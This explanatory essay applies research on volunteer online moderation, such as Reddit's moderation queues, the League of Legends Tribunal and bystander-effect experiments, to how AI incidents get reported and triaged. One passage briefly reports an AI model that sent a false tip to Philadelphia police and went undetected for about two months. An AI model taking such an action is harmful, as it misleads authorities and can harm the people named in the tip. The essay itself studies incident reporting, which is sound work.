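# What volunteer online moderation teaches about distributed reporting of AI incidents and failures

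## How a report of a problem becomes a response

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong, so that someone can fix the cause and others can avoid the same problem. Aviation and medicine have long relied on it. In artificial intelligence (AI) the practice is young, and much of it depends on people with no obligation to take part, such as users who flag a problem, researchers who fill in a form and volunteers who read the reports. Online communities have depended on similar unpaid work for decades. Members report bad posts, and other unpaid members decide what to do about them. Researchers have studied these communities closely, so there is a long record of how such arrangements succeed and fail.

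A volunteer moderator is an unpaid member of an online community who enforces its rules and handles reports. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this work from commercial moderation, in which paid reviewers apply one set of rules to a whole platform, and from crowdsourced moderation, in which any user can correct an entry, as on Wikipedia. On the discussion site Reddit, paid administrators oversee the whole site, while volunteers in each forum can write its rules, remove posts and ban people. Most online communities have no formal check on how moderators use such powers, and members do not usually elect moderators, according to *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026). Much of the job has little to do with punishment. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), a study of teenage moderators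 on the chat platform Discord, mentions welcoming newcomers, explaining the rules and organising events.

### From a bad answer to a repair

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that runs on an AI model the pharmacy rents from a developer. A father asks the chatbot how much painkiller to give a two-year-old, and it recommends a dose several times too high. His sister, a nurse, sees the answer on his phone.

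If the child takes the dose and falls ill, this is an AI incident, a real event in which an AI system caused harm or loss, or broke a policy. The chatbot's tendency to give such doses is an AI flaw, a condition or behaviour that allows someone or something to violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. Both definitions follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If the nurse steps in before the child swallows anything, the label depends on who keeps the record. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes cases of near harm, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

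Computer security has a settled description of how to respond to a flaw. CERT/CC, a centre that helps companies handle software vulnerabilities, sets it out in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which runs from discovery and reporting through validation, prioritisation and remediation to public awareness and deployment. The nurse's case fits a simpler version with five steps: someone notices the problem, someone reports it, someone sorts the report, someone able to fix the fault acts, and the reporter hears back.

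A wrong dose reads as smoothly as a right one, so the father has no reason to doubt it. Developers run automatic filters over what goes into and comes out of their models, but the filters miss a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even a visible injury may never count as an AI failure, because the hospital that treats the child might record an accidental overdose and not mention a chatbot. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel that a harm passes through on its way to a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise it as the work of an AI system, a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report and find it within scope.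 The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, a harm that drops out because no single victim has the money to pursue it and no journalist writes about it.

The nurse has noticed the problem and now has to tell somebody. She could press the thumbs-down under the answer. That is a flag, a one-click or short signal that something is wrong, with little or no explanation. She could also write a report, which is a fuller account of the problem, sent to someone she expects to act. A report takes longer because she has to describe what the father typed, what answer he got, when, and on which site. She may do neither. Plenty of other customers could have seen similar answers, and she may assume that one of them has already complained. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less duty to act when others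 could act instead. Or she may be willing to write but not know where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting channels and found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble working out where a report should go.

There are four kinds of channel for reporting AI problems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run forms for problems with their own systems. Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, take reports about any system. Security coordinators such as CERT/CC and the research organisation MITRE receive reports of vulnerabilities and work with the companies affected. Government offices are the newest channel. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October 2026 a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a process for AI developers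 to notify the US government of incidents. That channel is for companies, so a nurse with a screenshot of a problem would have to report it elsewhere.

Suppose she finds the developer's form and fills it in. The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports by validity, urgency and recipient. On Reddit, triage happens largely in the moderation queue, a single list of posts that users have reported or automatic filters have caught. Moderators can approve an item, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the discussion. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators and found no common method for working through the queue. Some go in order, while others look for the most urgent or severe items first or take reports from people before those from filters. Most have to leave the queue to look up the surrounding conversation or the user's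 history.

At this point the nurse's report could easily get lost among many complaints about rude answers, or it could reach a careful reader who cannot reproduce the fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The nurse probably doesn't know even that, though she knows which pharmacy it was.

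A moderator who judges a post harmful can usually delete it immediately, but whoever sorts the nurse's report will rarely be able to repair the chatbot. The pharmacy can switch it off or block questions about doses, but changing the model itself is up to the developer. Every other pharmacy that rents the same model has the same fault, and may not know until somebody tells it. CERT/CC treats remediation and deployment as separate phases because a software patch protects nobody until the people running the software install it. A coordinator, a body that passes a report to every party that needs it, can partly solve this problem. The problem is worst in a federated system, a network of independently run bodies that exchange information under common technical rules. Such a network has no central authority to order a repair everywhere, so a valid, correctly sorted report can still end up with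 someone who can't act on it.

Finally, the nurse should hear what happened. Social media platforms vary a lot in what they tell people who flag posts. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had flagged posts and looked at how platforms responded. YouTube showed a pop-up thanking the user and sent nothing about the outcome. Facebook typically promised to notify the user of its decision and kept a page for checking on old flags. Without an answer, the nurse cannot tell whether the chatbot was fixed or her report was ignored, and she has less reason to report the next problem. The developer also loses a check on its work, because in CERT/CC's scheme the reporter confirms that the fix works, and she can hardly do that if nobody tells her there is one.

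### Telling a responsive system from a neglected one

In a responsive system, most valid reports get a decision and an answer while action can still help. A neglected system still accepts reports but no longer decides or answers most of them in useful time. The two can look identical to a visitor, because the neglected system still has a form that returns a thank-you message. Four measures help to tell them apart.

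| Measure | How to work it out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports decided | Decisions divided by reports received over the same period | Decisions that came too late to matter |
| Time to decision | Median days from receipt to decision | Reports still waiting, which have no decision date |
| Share of reporters answered | Reporters who learned the outcome, divided by reporters who left contact details | Empty answers that explain nothing |
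| Share of valid reports that lead to a change | Valid reports that led to a fix or other action, divided by all valid reports | Valid reports that triage threw out by mistake |

How soon a report needs a response depends on the problem. A wrong dose for a toddler needs action within hours, while a misspelled drug name could wait for months.

Platforms in Europe already have to publish some of these figures. Under the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU text), a service that hosts users' content must confirm receipt of a notice of illegal content and tell the sender what it decided, both "without undue delay". At least once a year, it must also publish the number of notices it received, the action it took and the median time it needed, though most small firms are exempt from publishing. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's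 *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

An older example comes from security, where a US programme lets members of the public report vulnerabilities in federal agencies' systems. According to SC Magazine, people had sent in 4,091 submissions by the end of 2022, of which 1,330 were valid. The agencies had fixed 1,119 of the valid ones, or about 84%, in 38 days on average. Because only about a third of the submissions were valid, the last measure in the table divides by valid reports rather than all submissions.

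The measured delay in responding to an incident also depends on whether it is counted from the incident or from its detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Hoefer recounts that the company detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Measured from detection, the delay was perhaps a week or two, which leaves out the two months or so before anyone noticed.

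### A queue with ten volunteers

If a database receives 100 reports a week and each of its ten volunteers can decide 11, together they can decide 110 and keep up. If two volunteers then leave, the remaining eight can decide only 8 × 11 = 88, and the backlog of undecided reports grows by 12 a week. After a year, the backlog is 12 × 52 = 624 reports. At 88 a week, a report that arrives then waits about seven weeks (624 ÷ 88) for its turn.

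The system still looks healthy by the first measure, the share of reports decided, because the volunteers decided 88% of the year's reports. But a decision that takes seven weeks is useless when the report is about a dangerous dose. If the volunteers took the most urgent reports first, the nurse would get her decision within days, but the 12 least urgent reports each week would never get one. Waiting times would then look fine, and the loss would appear in the share decided.

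Nine volunteers would have cleared 99 reports a week and ended the year with a backlog of 52, a wait of about half a week. The second departure therefore accounts for 572 of the 624 reports in the backlog. Replacing both people after a year would restore capacity to 110 a week, but that leaves room for only 10 old reports a week, so clearing all 624 would take more than 62 weeks.

The eight could keep up if each cleared 12.5 reports a week, about 14% more than before. That may be tolerable for a month, but over a year it risks burnout, a lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by the demands of a role. If one more person leaves, the other seven would each need to clear 14.3. Goldberg and colleagues note that some moderators end up doing more of the work than others, so an average of 12.5 could easily mean 20 for one person.

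Real queues are less steady than this one because reports arrive in bursts and volunteers take holidays, but changes in the team are fairly common. Smith and Hill tracked 316 Reddit forums for an average of 37 days each and found that moderators joined or left in 31% of them. They chose forums with a history of conflict over moderation, so the figure may well be lower for forums with less conflict.

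The backlog can also stop growing because slow answers discourage people from reporting. If they put off 12 of the 100 people who would otherwise write each week, 88 reports arrive and the eight volunteers clear them all. The share of new reports decided rises to 100% and the wait stops getting longer, but the volunteers hear of fewer problems than before.

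## League of Legends: why most witnesses do not report

Slow answers discourage some people from reporting, but many witnesses never report anything. There is a large record of this from League of Legends, an online game in which two teams of five players, often strangers, spend 30 to 40 minutes trying to destroy each other's base. Some players insult their teammates in the chat, and some lose on purpose. From 2011 the game's developer, Riot Games, ran the Tribunal, a system in which experienced players judged those with the most complaints against them. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, collected all the Tribunal data available in April 2013.

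After a match, each player saw a scoreboard with a red button for reporting other players. A player could report each person once per match, choosing one of ten categories such as offensive language, spamming or "intentional feeding" (deliberately letting the other team kill you). Comments were optional.

A single report had almost no effect, because Riot sent a player to the Tribunal only after a few hundred reports. Each case contained up to five matches, picked at random from those in which someone had reported the player. Reviewers could read the full chat, the complaints and everyone's performance statistics, all without names. Between 100 and 150 reviewers voted on each case, and the majority decided. Punishments ranged from a one-week ban to a permanent one.

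The data cover 10.9 million reports on 1.46 million players, from six million matches in North America, Western Europe and South Korea. There is roughly one verdict per player, so even at 100 votes a case the reviewers must have cast about 146 million votes, which suggests that finding people to review cases was not the difficulty.

### How many witnesses report

Reporters were scarcer, with a mean of 1.8 reports per match and a median of one. Four teammates see an insult in a team's own chat, while all nine other players see deliberately bad play or an insult in the all-player chat. So on average, about 45% of witnesses reported if there were four, and 20% if there were nine. Kwak and colleagues relate the low numbers to the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. The usual explanation for this effect is diffusion of responsibility.

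These percentages probably overstate how often witnesses report. The Tribunal held only matches with at least one report, so matches that nobody reported are missing. Suppose nine witnesses each report independently with the same probability. For matches with at least one report to average 1.8 reports, that probability has to be about 16%, and about one match in five would have no report. The accused players had also each collected hundreds of reports, so their conduct was probably worse than what players usually put up with.

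Some of the silent players, however, may have seen nothing worth reporting, perhaps because they thought a teammate was just having a bad game. Reviewers pardoned 19% of the accused in North America, 14% in Western Europe and 15% in South Korea, even though each had received hundreds of reports. The figure was 26% for spamming in South Korea. Conduct that is easy to recognise also drew more reports, with an average of 2.09 per match for intentional feeding and 1.60 for an offensive player name.

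Surveys do include people who did nothing. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) cites one in which 86% of social media users knew that they could report content, and 60% of those had done so at least once. That is about half of all users, but it counts anyone who has ever reported anything. The paper also cites Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which found that in 2023 only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention* that under 30% of young adults intervene in any way against cyberbullying, and that most of those interventions are passive ones such as flagging.

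The surveys support the view that most witnesses stay silent, but they do not show that the presence of other witnesses is the reason. The Tribunal data cannot show this either, because a standard match always has ten players, which leaves no small audiences to compare with large ones. Within a match, some conduct is seen by four people and some by nine, but the conduct itself also differs in kind, so any difference in reporting might not be due to the number of witnesses.

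### When a teammate asks

Kwak and colleagues tested more directly whether witnesses who stay silent can be prompted to report. They looked at players accused of feeding or otherwise helping the enemy. Opponents can see this happening but benefit from it, so they have little reason to report it. The odds that opponents reported the player were 16.37 times higher in matches where the word "report" appeared in the all-player chat than in matches where it did not.

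An odds ratio of 16 means a less than 16-fold increase in the probability that opponents reported, and the size of the increase depends on how often they reported in matches without the word. If they reported in 5% of those matches, the odds ratio of 16.37 would imply a probability of about 46% in matches with the word, or nine times as high. If they reported in 20%, the probability would rise to about 80%, or four times as high.

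It is less clear that the request caused the difference. Nobody assigned requests at random, and a teammate is more likely to write "report him" when the conduct is blatant, which is also when opponents would notice it without being asked. The test also counts any use of the word "report", including threats. Riot had turned off all-player chat by default in new installations from April 2012, so opponents who read the request had probably chosen to see the other team's messages, and may have been more involved in the match than most.

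Even if the request did matter, it may have worked by giving information. To opponents, a player who keeps dying on purpose looks much like a bad one. They learn from a teammate's complaint that the deaths are deliberate, and might then report the player without feeling any more responsible than before. Some outside evidence does suggest that requests themselves matter. A systematic review that *To Ignore, to Join in, or to Intervene* draws on lists a victim's request for help among ten factors associated with how online bystanders respond. But this is only an association, and Kwak and colleagues go too far when they say that a request neutralises the bystander effect.

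### The volunteer's dilemma

Witnesses who care about a problem might also stay silent because each hopes someone else will report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose that n people see a problem, and each gains b if at least one of them reports it. Anyone who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. They all decide at the same time and cannot talk to each other. Each would rather report the problem than have nobody do it, but would most like someone else to report it.

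With a single witness the answer is easy, because b − c is more than nothing, and the witness reports. With two or more, there is a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing it alone. Let q be the probability that a given witness stays silent. A witness who reports gets b − c for certain. A witness who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the better one. This gives

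q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that nobody reports is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of reporting is a fifth of its benefit (c/b = 0.2), the results are as follows.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 1.6 | Close to 20% |

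As the number of witnesses grows, each one becomes much less likely to report, but the average number of reports barely changes because there are more witnesses. The chance that nobody reports rises, but never above 20%. In this model, a larger audience is worse for the victim, but most of this effect has occurred by the time there are five witnesses.

The model can reproduce the average of 1.8 in League of Legends. With nine witnesses and a burden of reporting equal to a quarter of the benefit, it produces the same average among matches with at least one report. This is not evidence that the model is right, because the burden was chosen to fit. But it does show that 84% of witnesses can stay silent without being indifferent, as long as one report is enough.

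Riot waited for hundreds of complaints in the Tribunal, so a player who knew this could reasonably think that one more would change nothing. This reason for not reporting differs from expecting somebody else to act, and the model does not include it. It also does not cover cases where reporting is more burdensome for some people than for others, where people can see whether others have already reported, or where they do not notice the problem.

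Witnesses fail to notice abuse more often than one might expect. Yang and colleagues had 34 young adults use a simulated social network in which AI-run characters bullied one another. Some participants scrolled past abuse that they were able to recognise. Others confused the victim with the bully for up to half an hour, even while writing to them. Participants who did pay attention often thought about themselves ("I don't usually do this") before they thought about the people involved. The study was small and the setting artificial, but participants knew they were there to practise intervening, so people on a real network may well miss more.

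The model also leaves out people's concern about what others will think. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) presents a model in which this concern is the main cause of the bystander effect. If each of N people has a probability r of disapproving of an intervention, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − r)^N. If r is 12%, that chance is 32% for three people and 40% for four. Someone who minds embarrassment twice as much as they enjoy approval will act only if the chance is below a third, so they step in with three people and hold back with four, even if they don't expect anyone else to act.

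Ng and Clifton checked their model against 42 studies. They restrict it to ambiguous situations without physical danger, because the bystander effect shrinks or reverses when the danger is clear and witnesses know how to help. The model also fits public interventions better than flags, which are usually confidential. The US adults in *Big Five traits and cyberbullying severity as predictors of cyberbystander behavior* rated themselves more likely to stay passive than to flag a post, even when the bullying was severe. For milder bullying, they rated themselves more likely to confront the bully than to flag the post. This suggests that embarrassment isn't the main obstacle to flagging, because it should make people much more willing to flag a post than to argue with a bully.

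Some people doubt that reporting does any good. *To report or not report*, from Temple University's Fox School of Business, describes a study of 291 active Facebook users by Jason Thatcher and colleagues. Feeling responsible, sensing that harm was close and believing that a report would make a difference all motivated people to report, according to the same school's *Why Don't We Report Cyberbullying*. An easily reached button and the option to stay anonymous also helped. In the volunteer's dilemma, the first three factors raise b or the share of it that a witness expects to get, while an accessible button lowers c.

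### What a larger audience changes

*Bystanding or standing by* (Obermaier, Fawzi and Koch, 2016) tested whether the number of witnesses matters. Students saw a Facebook group in which one member harshly insulted another who had asked for lecture notes. A line above the posts gave the number of members who had already seen them. In the first experiment, with 66 students in the analysis, students felt about equally responsible and were about equally willing to step in whether the number was 24 or 5,025.

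The second experiment, with 266 students, added audiences of 2 and 224. On a five-point scale, the average feeling of responsibility was 2.50 with 2 witnesses, 1.95 with 24, 2.37 with 224 and 2.12 with 5,025. Students felt less responsible with 24 or 5,025 witnesses than with 2, but the difference between 2 and 224 was not significant. When Obermaier and colleagues compared 2 witnesses with 5,025, the larger number lowered the intention to intervene only indirectly, by making students feel less responsible. A more severe insult had the opposite effect.

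So there is some diffusion of responsibility online, but it is weak and does not grow steadily with the crowd. Even this may overstate the effect, because the analysis left out students who could not roughly recall the view count they had seen, about four in ten in the second experiment. Ordinary users presumably pay no more attention to view counts than students in an experiment do. The students also only said what they would do.

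To measure how people respond to bullying, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) built EatSnap.Love, a simulated network for sharing pictures of food, and exposed nearly 300 people to four bullying messages, Newswise reports. Some users saw how large their audience was and were notified that each post they read triggered an alert to others. These users stepped in more often, which the researchers put down to a stronger sense of accountability and personal responsibility.

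Reminding people of a large audience did not make them more passive, contrary to a simple reading of the bystander effect. Other people can be potential helpers, whose presence gives a witness an excuse to wait, but they can also be observers who know that the witness saw the abuse and did nothing. The view counts in the Facebook experiments showed students only how many potential helpers there were. On EatSnap.Love, users also learned that others could see what they had read, so it was harder to pretend that they had missed the abuse. In League of Legends, nine players share a match, but a player who doesn't report abuse has little reason to fear that anybody will find out.

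### Whose harm gets reported

Underreporting would be easier to correct for if it were equally common in all kinds of cases. Enock and colleagues ran five experiments in the US to test whether it is. In the first, 316 people, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, read a news story followed by comments about one of the two parties. Twenty-four of the comments were abusive, including threats and dehumanising slurs, and 24 were mildly critical. Participants had to flag whatever they found offensive and would normally want to report. The other experiments covered vaccination, climate change and abortion.

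Participants flagged about half of the abusive comments, and they were between 17% and 63% more likely to flag abuse when it targeted their own side. If the two rates average 50%, a 17% gap means flagging about 54% of the abuse against one's own side and 46% of the abuse against the other, while a 63% gap means about 62% and 38%. A platform that ranked problems by the number of flags would then rank identical abuse differently depending on who read it. Missing judgements cause similar trouble elsewhere, such as missing ratings on Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections.

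The Tribunal data show a milder version of this pattern. An offensive player name bothers both teams equally, and only opponents reported it in 23,966 matches, compared with 16,339 in which only teammates did. Teammates reported every other category of offense more often than opponents did, usually because the conduct had hurt them. Most reports came from matches that the accused's team had lost, but reviewers pardoned fewer players who had lost than players who had won, so frustration at losing did not obviously make the reports less accurate.

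These biases also matter for AI systems, at least where users disagree about what counts as a bad answer. Flags on a chatbot's answers about abortion would probably reflect its users' views as much as the chatbot's behavior. Reports of a wrong painkiller dose should be less biased.

### A report button or a direct request

The pharmacy in the earlier example could put a small thumbs-down button under every chatbot answer and wait for people to use it. Or it could ask for a report when something seems to have gone wrong, such as when a user writes "that can't be right" or repeats a question about a dose. It might ask, "Did this answer give a wrong dose? Send it to our pharmacist."

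The request has an advantage because a conversation with a chatbot, unlike a post on social media, is usually private, so the person reading the answer may be its only witness. Other customers may have received similar answers, but the pharmacy could truthfully tell the user that nobody else can report this conversation. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lone witness always reports if the benefit exceeds the burden of reporting.

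Asking at the right moment can also make reporting easier. Zhang and colleagues describe how flagging requires users to fit their complaint into the platform's categories, which takes effort. The pharmacy already has the conversation, the time and perhaps the model version, and could attach them to the report with the user's permission. If this reduced the effort from 20% of the benefit to 5%, the chance of a group of ten producing no report would fall from 17% to about 4%. The same changes would help a passive button, so they are worth making whichever design the pharmacy chooses.

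The evidence for the request itself is weaker than the figure of 16.37 suggests, because that figure comes from players asking other players, and a pop-up from a company may have much less effect. *Not All Interventions are Made Equal* (2025) describes a closer test, in which 206 people tried out a new social network for 15 minutes and saw four instances of harassment. The network's guidelines and pop-up messages varied in how strongly they stressed personal responsibility and the user's ability to help. People who got a strong message about responsibility and a weak one about ability intervened the most, but only in private, such as by messaging someone directly. This is encouraging because reporting to a pharmacist is also private. But participants also found the reporting options unclear and thought that intervening rarely made a difference, so a request should say who will read the report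 and what will happen next.

In experiments by Enock and colleagues, participants who were explicitly told to flag offensive comments flagged about half of the abuse, whereas only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful content they saw. Much of the gap is probably due to the setting, because participants were paid to read the comments and some of the abuse was extreme. Participants also showed the group bias despite the instructions, so asking people to report will not make their reports impartial.

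More reports also mean more work for the volunteers. Suppose that 100 users a week receive a dangerous answer. If 20% of them use a passive button, the pharmacy gets 20 valid reports. If the software asks them for a report and half respond, it gets 50. But the software can only guess when an answer has failed, so it might also ask 1,000 people whose answers were fine. If 8% of those send a report anyway, the total rises by 80 to 130. Ten volunteers who can together decide 110 reports a week would fall behind by 20 every week, and the dangerous cases would wait in the same queue as the rest. The pharmacy would do better to ask only after answers about doses or other signs of serious harm, and keep the button for everything else.

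Neither design would have helped the father, because he believed the wrong dose and so did nothing to trigger a question. The pharmacy could catch some of these cases by asking later, for instance, whether a doctor or pharmacist had corrected the advice. His sister did notice the error, but she was reading over his shoulder and may never have had the chat open on her own phone. A link that lets someone other than the user send in an answer would take little work to add.

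The pharmacy can also assign the request at random, which Kwak and colleagues could not do. Half of the users would see only the button, and the other half would also get the request. Counting reports would not show which works better, because the pop-up request will almost certainly produce more of them. A pharmacist would have to check a random sample of conversations from both groups, including unreported ones, and work out what share of the dangerous answers users reported.

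## Reddit: workload, conflict and why moderators quit

Somebody has to read the reports that witnesses send, and on Reddit volunteers do most of this work. They made 59% of the site's content removals in 2021, according to Coda Story, and paid staff made most of the rest.

Nearly all of the moderators whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed use the moderation queue, which includes both users' reports and posts caught by AutoModerator. Moderators can set up this program to flag or remove new posts that match patterns they have written. Posts that it holds back appear only in the queue, so a harmless one stays hidden until a moderator checks it. The matching can be crude. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that AutoModerator removed under a ban on transgender topics because the word "entrenched" contains the letters "tren".

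Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, counted 25,812 moderation actions a day in 126 forums, and bots performed 73% of them. Bots removed 7,222 posts and comments a day and approved 218. Human moderators removed 2,298 and approved 2,176, so almost half of these human decisions left the content up. Ordinary users can't see approvals, so a moderator who spends an evening checking reports and finds nothing wrong appears to them to have done nothing.

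Moderators also answer private messages, which arrive in a shared inbox called modmail. Many come from people they have banned. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports that moderators permanently banned over 4.9 million users in 2021. Reddit requires moderators to let these users appeal. A user can write an appeal in one sentence, but the moderator then has to look through the user's history, ask questions and wait for replies, some of which are abusive.

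### At least 466 hours a day

In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) estimated what this labour would be worth if Reddit had to pay for it. They used moderation logs, private records of who did what and when, from 126 forums. Of these, 84 published their logs through a bot and 42 agreed to share theirs. Excluding bots' actions, the data covered more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people, for an average of 142 days per forum.

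The logs record when a moderator finished an action, but not how long it took. If a moderator finished two actions within 60 seconds, the researchers took the gap as the time spent on the second. For an action that followed a longer gap, they used the moderator's median time for that kind of action. By this measure, moderators in the sample spent an average of 68 seconds a day on moderation, with a median of 10 seconds.

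To extend the sample to the whole site, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a moderator's daily time from public information, such as how busy the forum is and how often the moderator posts comments with an official badge. For the 21,522 active moderators on Reddit in 2020, it gave a total of 466 hours a day, or about 78 seconds each. A second method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours a day. The researchers then looked up what freelancers on Upwork charge for similar work. The median rate among the 31 they found in the US was $20 an hour, which values the moderators' work at about $3.4 million a year (466 × 365 × $20), or 3% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The estimate is $1.0 million at the median rate in the Philippines and $4.4 million at the mean rate in the US.

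The hours are a minimum because the logs leave out modmail, discussions among moderators, bot writing and everything in private forums. The 60-second rule also leaves out slow thinking, so ten minutes spent reading a thread before removing one comment might count as a few seconds.

The unmeasured work could take much more time than the measured work. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, 57 of the 110 moderators reported working six hours a week or more, whereas 78 seconds a day is only nine minutes a week. Respondents were probably more active than most moderators, and some may have overestimated their hours, but this seems unlikely to explain a forty-fold gap.

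Moderators also share the work unevenly. The most active 10% accounted for 68% of the time that Li and colleagues measured. If a team of ten divided its work in the same way, one person would do about two-thirds of it. If that person left, the other nine would have to do about three times as much as before.

A heavy workload may also affect how members treat their moderators. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, classified 1.89 million public posts and comments that mention moderators. Members of forums with fewer than five posts and comments a day per moderator used 2.5 times as much positive language about their moderators as members of forums with twenty times that load. The comparison adjusts for topic and size, but the difference could arise because well-liked moderators find it easier to recruit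 help.

### Why moderators leave

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, surveyed volunteer moderators of Facebook groups and Reddit forums. They found that struggles with fellow moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and a lack of time were sources of distress, and that all three were related to people's reasons for quitting. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information, *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023), adds daily exposure to toxic behaviour to these sources of distress.

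Other moderators seem to be a large part of the problem. Most research on helping moderators has focused on making toxic content easier to detect or less distressing to assess. That doesn't help a moderator whose team leader is a bully. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that volunteers may also need help handling conflict.

However, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, another survey, found that the more often moderators saw distressing content, the more distressed they were. In an experiment summarised in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 fake posts, and researchers tested whether pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks would help. The pictures made little difference, and people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative reactions. The damage seems to build up over time,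 so nicer breaks are unlikely to be enough.

None of this shows that conflict makes moderators quit. Exhausted people quarrel more and judge their colleagues more harshly, so burnout may cause some of the conflict. A surge in reports could also cause both burnout and conflict, in which case mediation wouldn't reduce the workload behind them. Former moderators may settle on a reason only after they leave, and an argument is easier to remember than a slow loss of interest. Those who were most fed up may also be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

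A better study would follow teams over time and record workload and conflict before anyone leaves. Better still, researchers could give extra help to randomly chosen teams and see whether fewer of their members quit.

### Who takes which report

Some of the work that wears moderators out is unnecessary. A forum's moderators share one queue, and no item is assigned to anyone. In the survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 74.5% had at some point unintentionally worked on the same report as a colleague. This was rare for most, but it happened often in some large teams, and one moderator complained that it wasted time when there was almost always a backlog. Newer versions of the queue show who else is active, though another moderator found the indicators too subtle and unreliable to use. Some moderators start at the bottom or middle of the queue to avoid working on the same reports as their colleagues.

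In an earlier paper, *Modeling the Modqueue*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) simulated teams of two to ten moderators clearing 100 equally long reports. All saw the reports in the same order, and each opened the first unfinished report 60% of the time and the second 40%. On average, the teams took 2.7 times as long as they would have with a perfect division of work. Ten moderators needed 208 units of time instead of 50, and each of them opened about 60 reports to finish ten. Going from two moderators to ten reduced the time by only 35%.

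The real loss is surely smaller, because the simulated moderators all work at once and never look beyond the second report. But the simulation shows why adding volunteers to a shared queue can help less than expected. The researchers suggest showing moderators the queue in different orders, for example by reversing it for half the team.

Reports that everybody skips are harder to notice than duplicated work. Some moderators in the survey left difficult items for a more experienced colleague, and while some of them left a note or sent a message, others did not mention doing so. Diffusion of responsibility can also occur here. If each of five moderators independently skips a hard case 80% of the time, the chance that all five skip it is 0.8^5, or 33%.

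The order in which moderators review reports also affects which ones go unreviewed. Someone who starts with the newest reports may never reach the oldest, so one moderator considered it fairer to start with the oldest. Moderators can also miss follow-up steps, because an item disappears from the queue after the first action. A moderator who removes a comment and also wants to ban its author has to find that person again.

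### When moderators overrule one another

Consulting a colleague can help with hard cases, and 58% of the moderators in the survey do so while reviewing, but moderators sometimes disagree. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 forums that publish their logs, covering the five years ending in November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions about the same content.

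Disputed cases account for 13.54% of the actions, which the paper describes as one in seven cases. This overstates how common disputes are, because each disputed case involves at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can come from at most about 289,000 cases, or about 8% of the 3.7 million comments.

In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. Only 8% began and ended with a human. Human moderators therefore seem to overrule one another in fewer than 1% of cases. Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of disputes involved only humans, which is incompatible with the other figures unless it is a share of actions rather than disputes.

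That low rate doesn't rule out conflict among moderators as a major reason for quitting, because the logs only record disagreements that somebody acted on. A moderator who thinks a colleague is wrong may argue about it on Discord, or say nothing and eventually leave. The forums in the study were also mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

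When one human moderator overruled another, the one who made the final decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. However, 51 days is small compared with the average tenure that Weld and colleagues could detect, which was over four years. Rank could also explain the difference, because a newcomer may hesitate to overrule a veteran even when the veteran is wrong.

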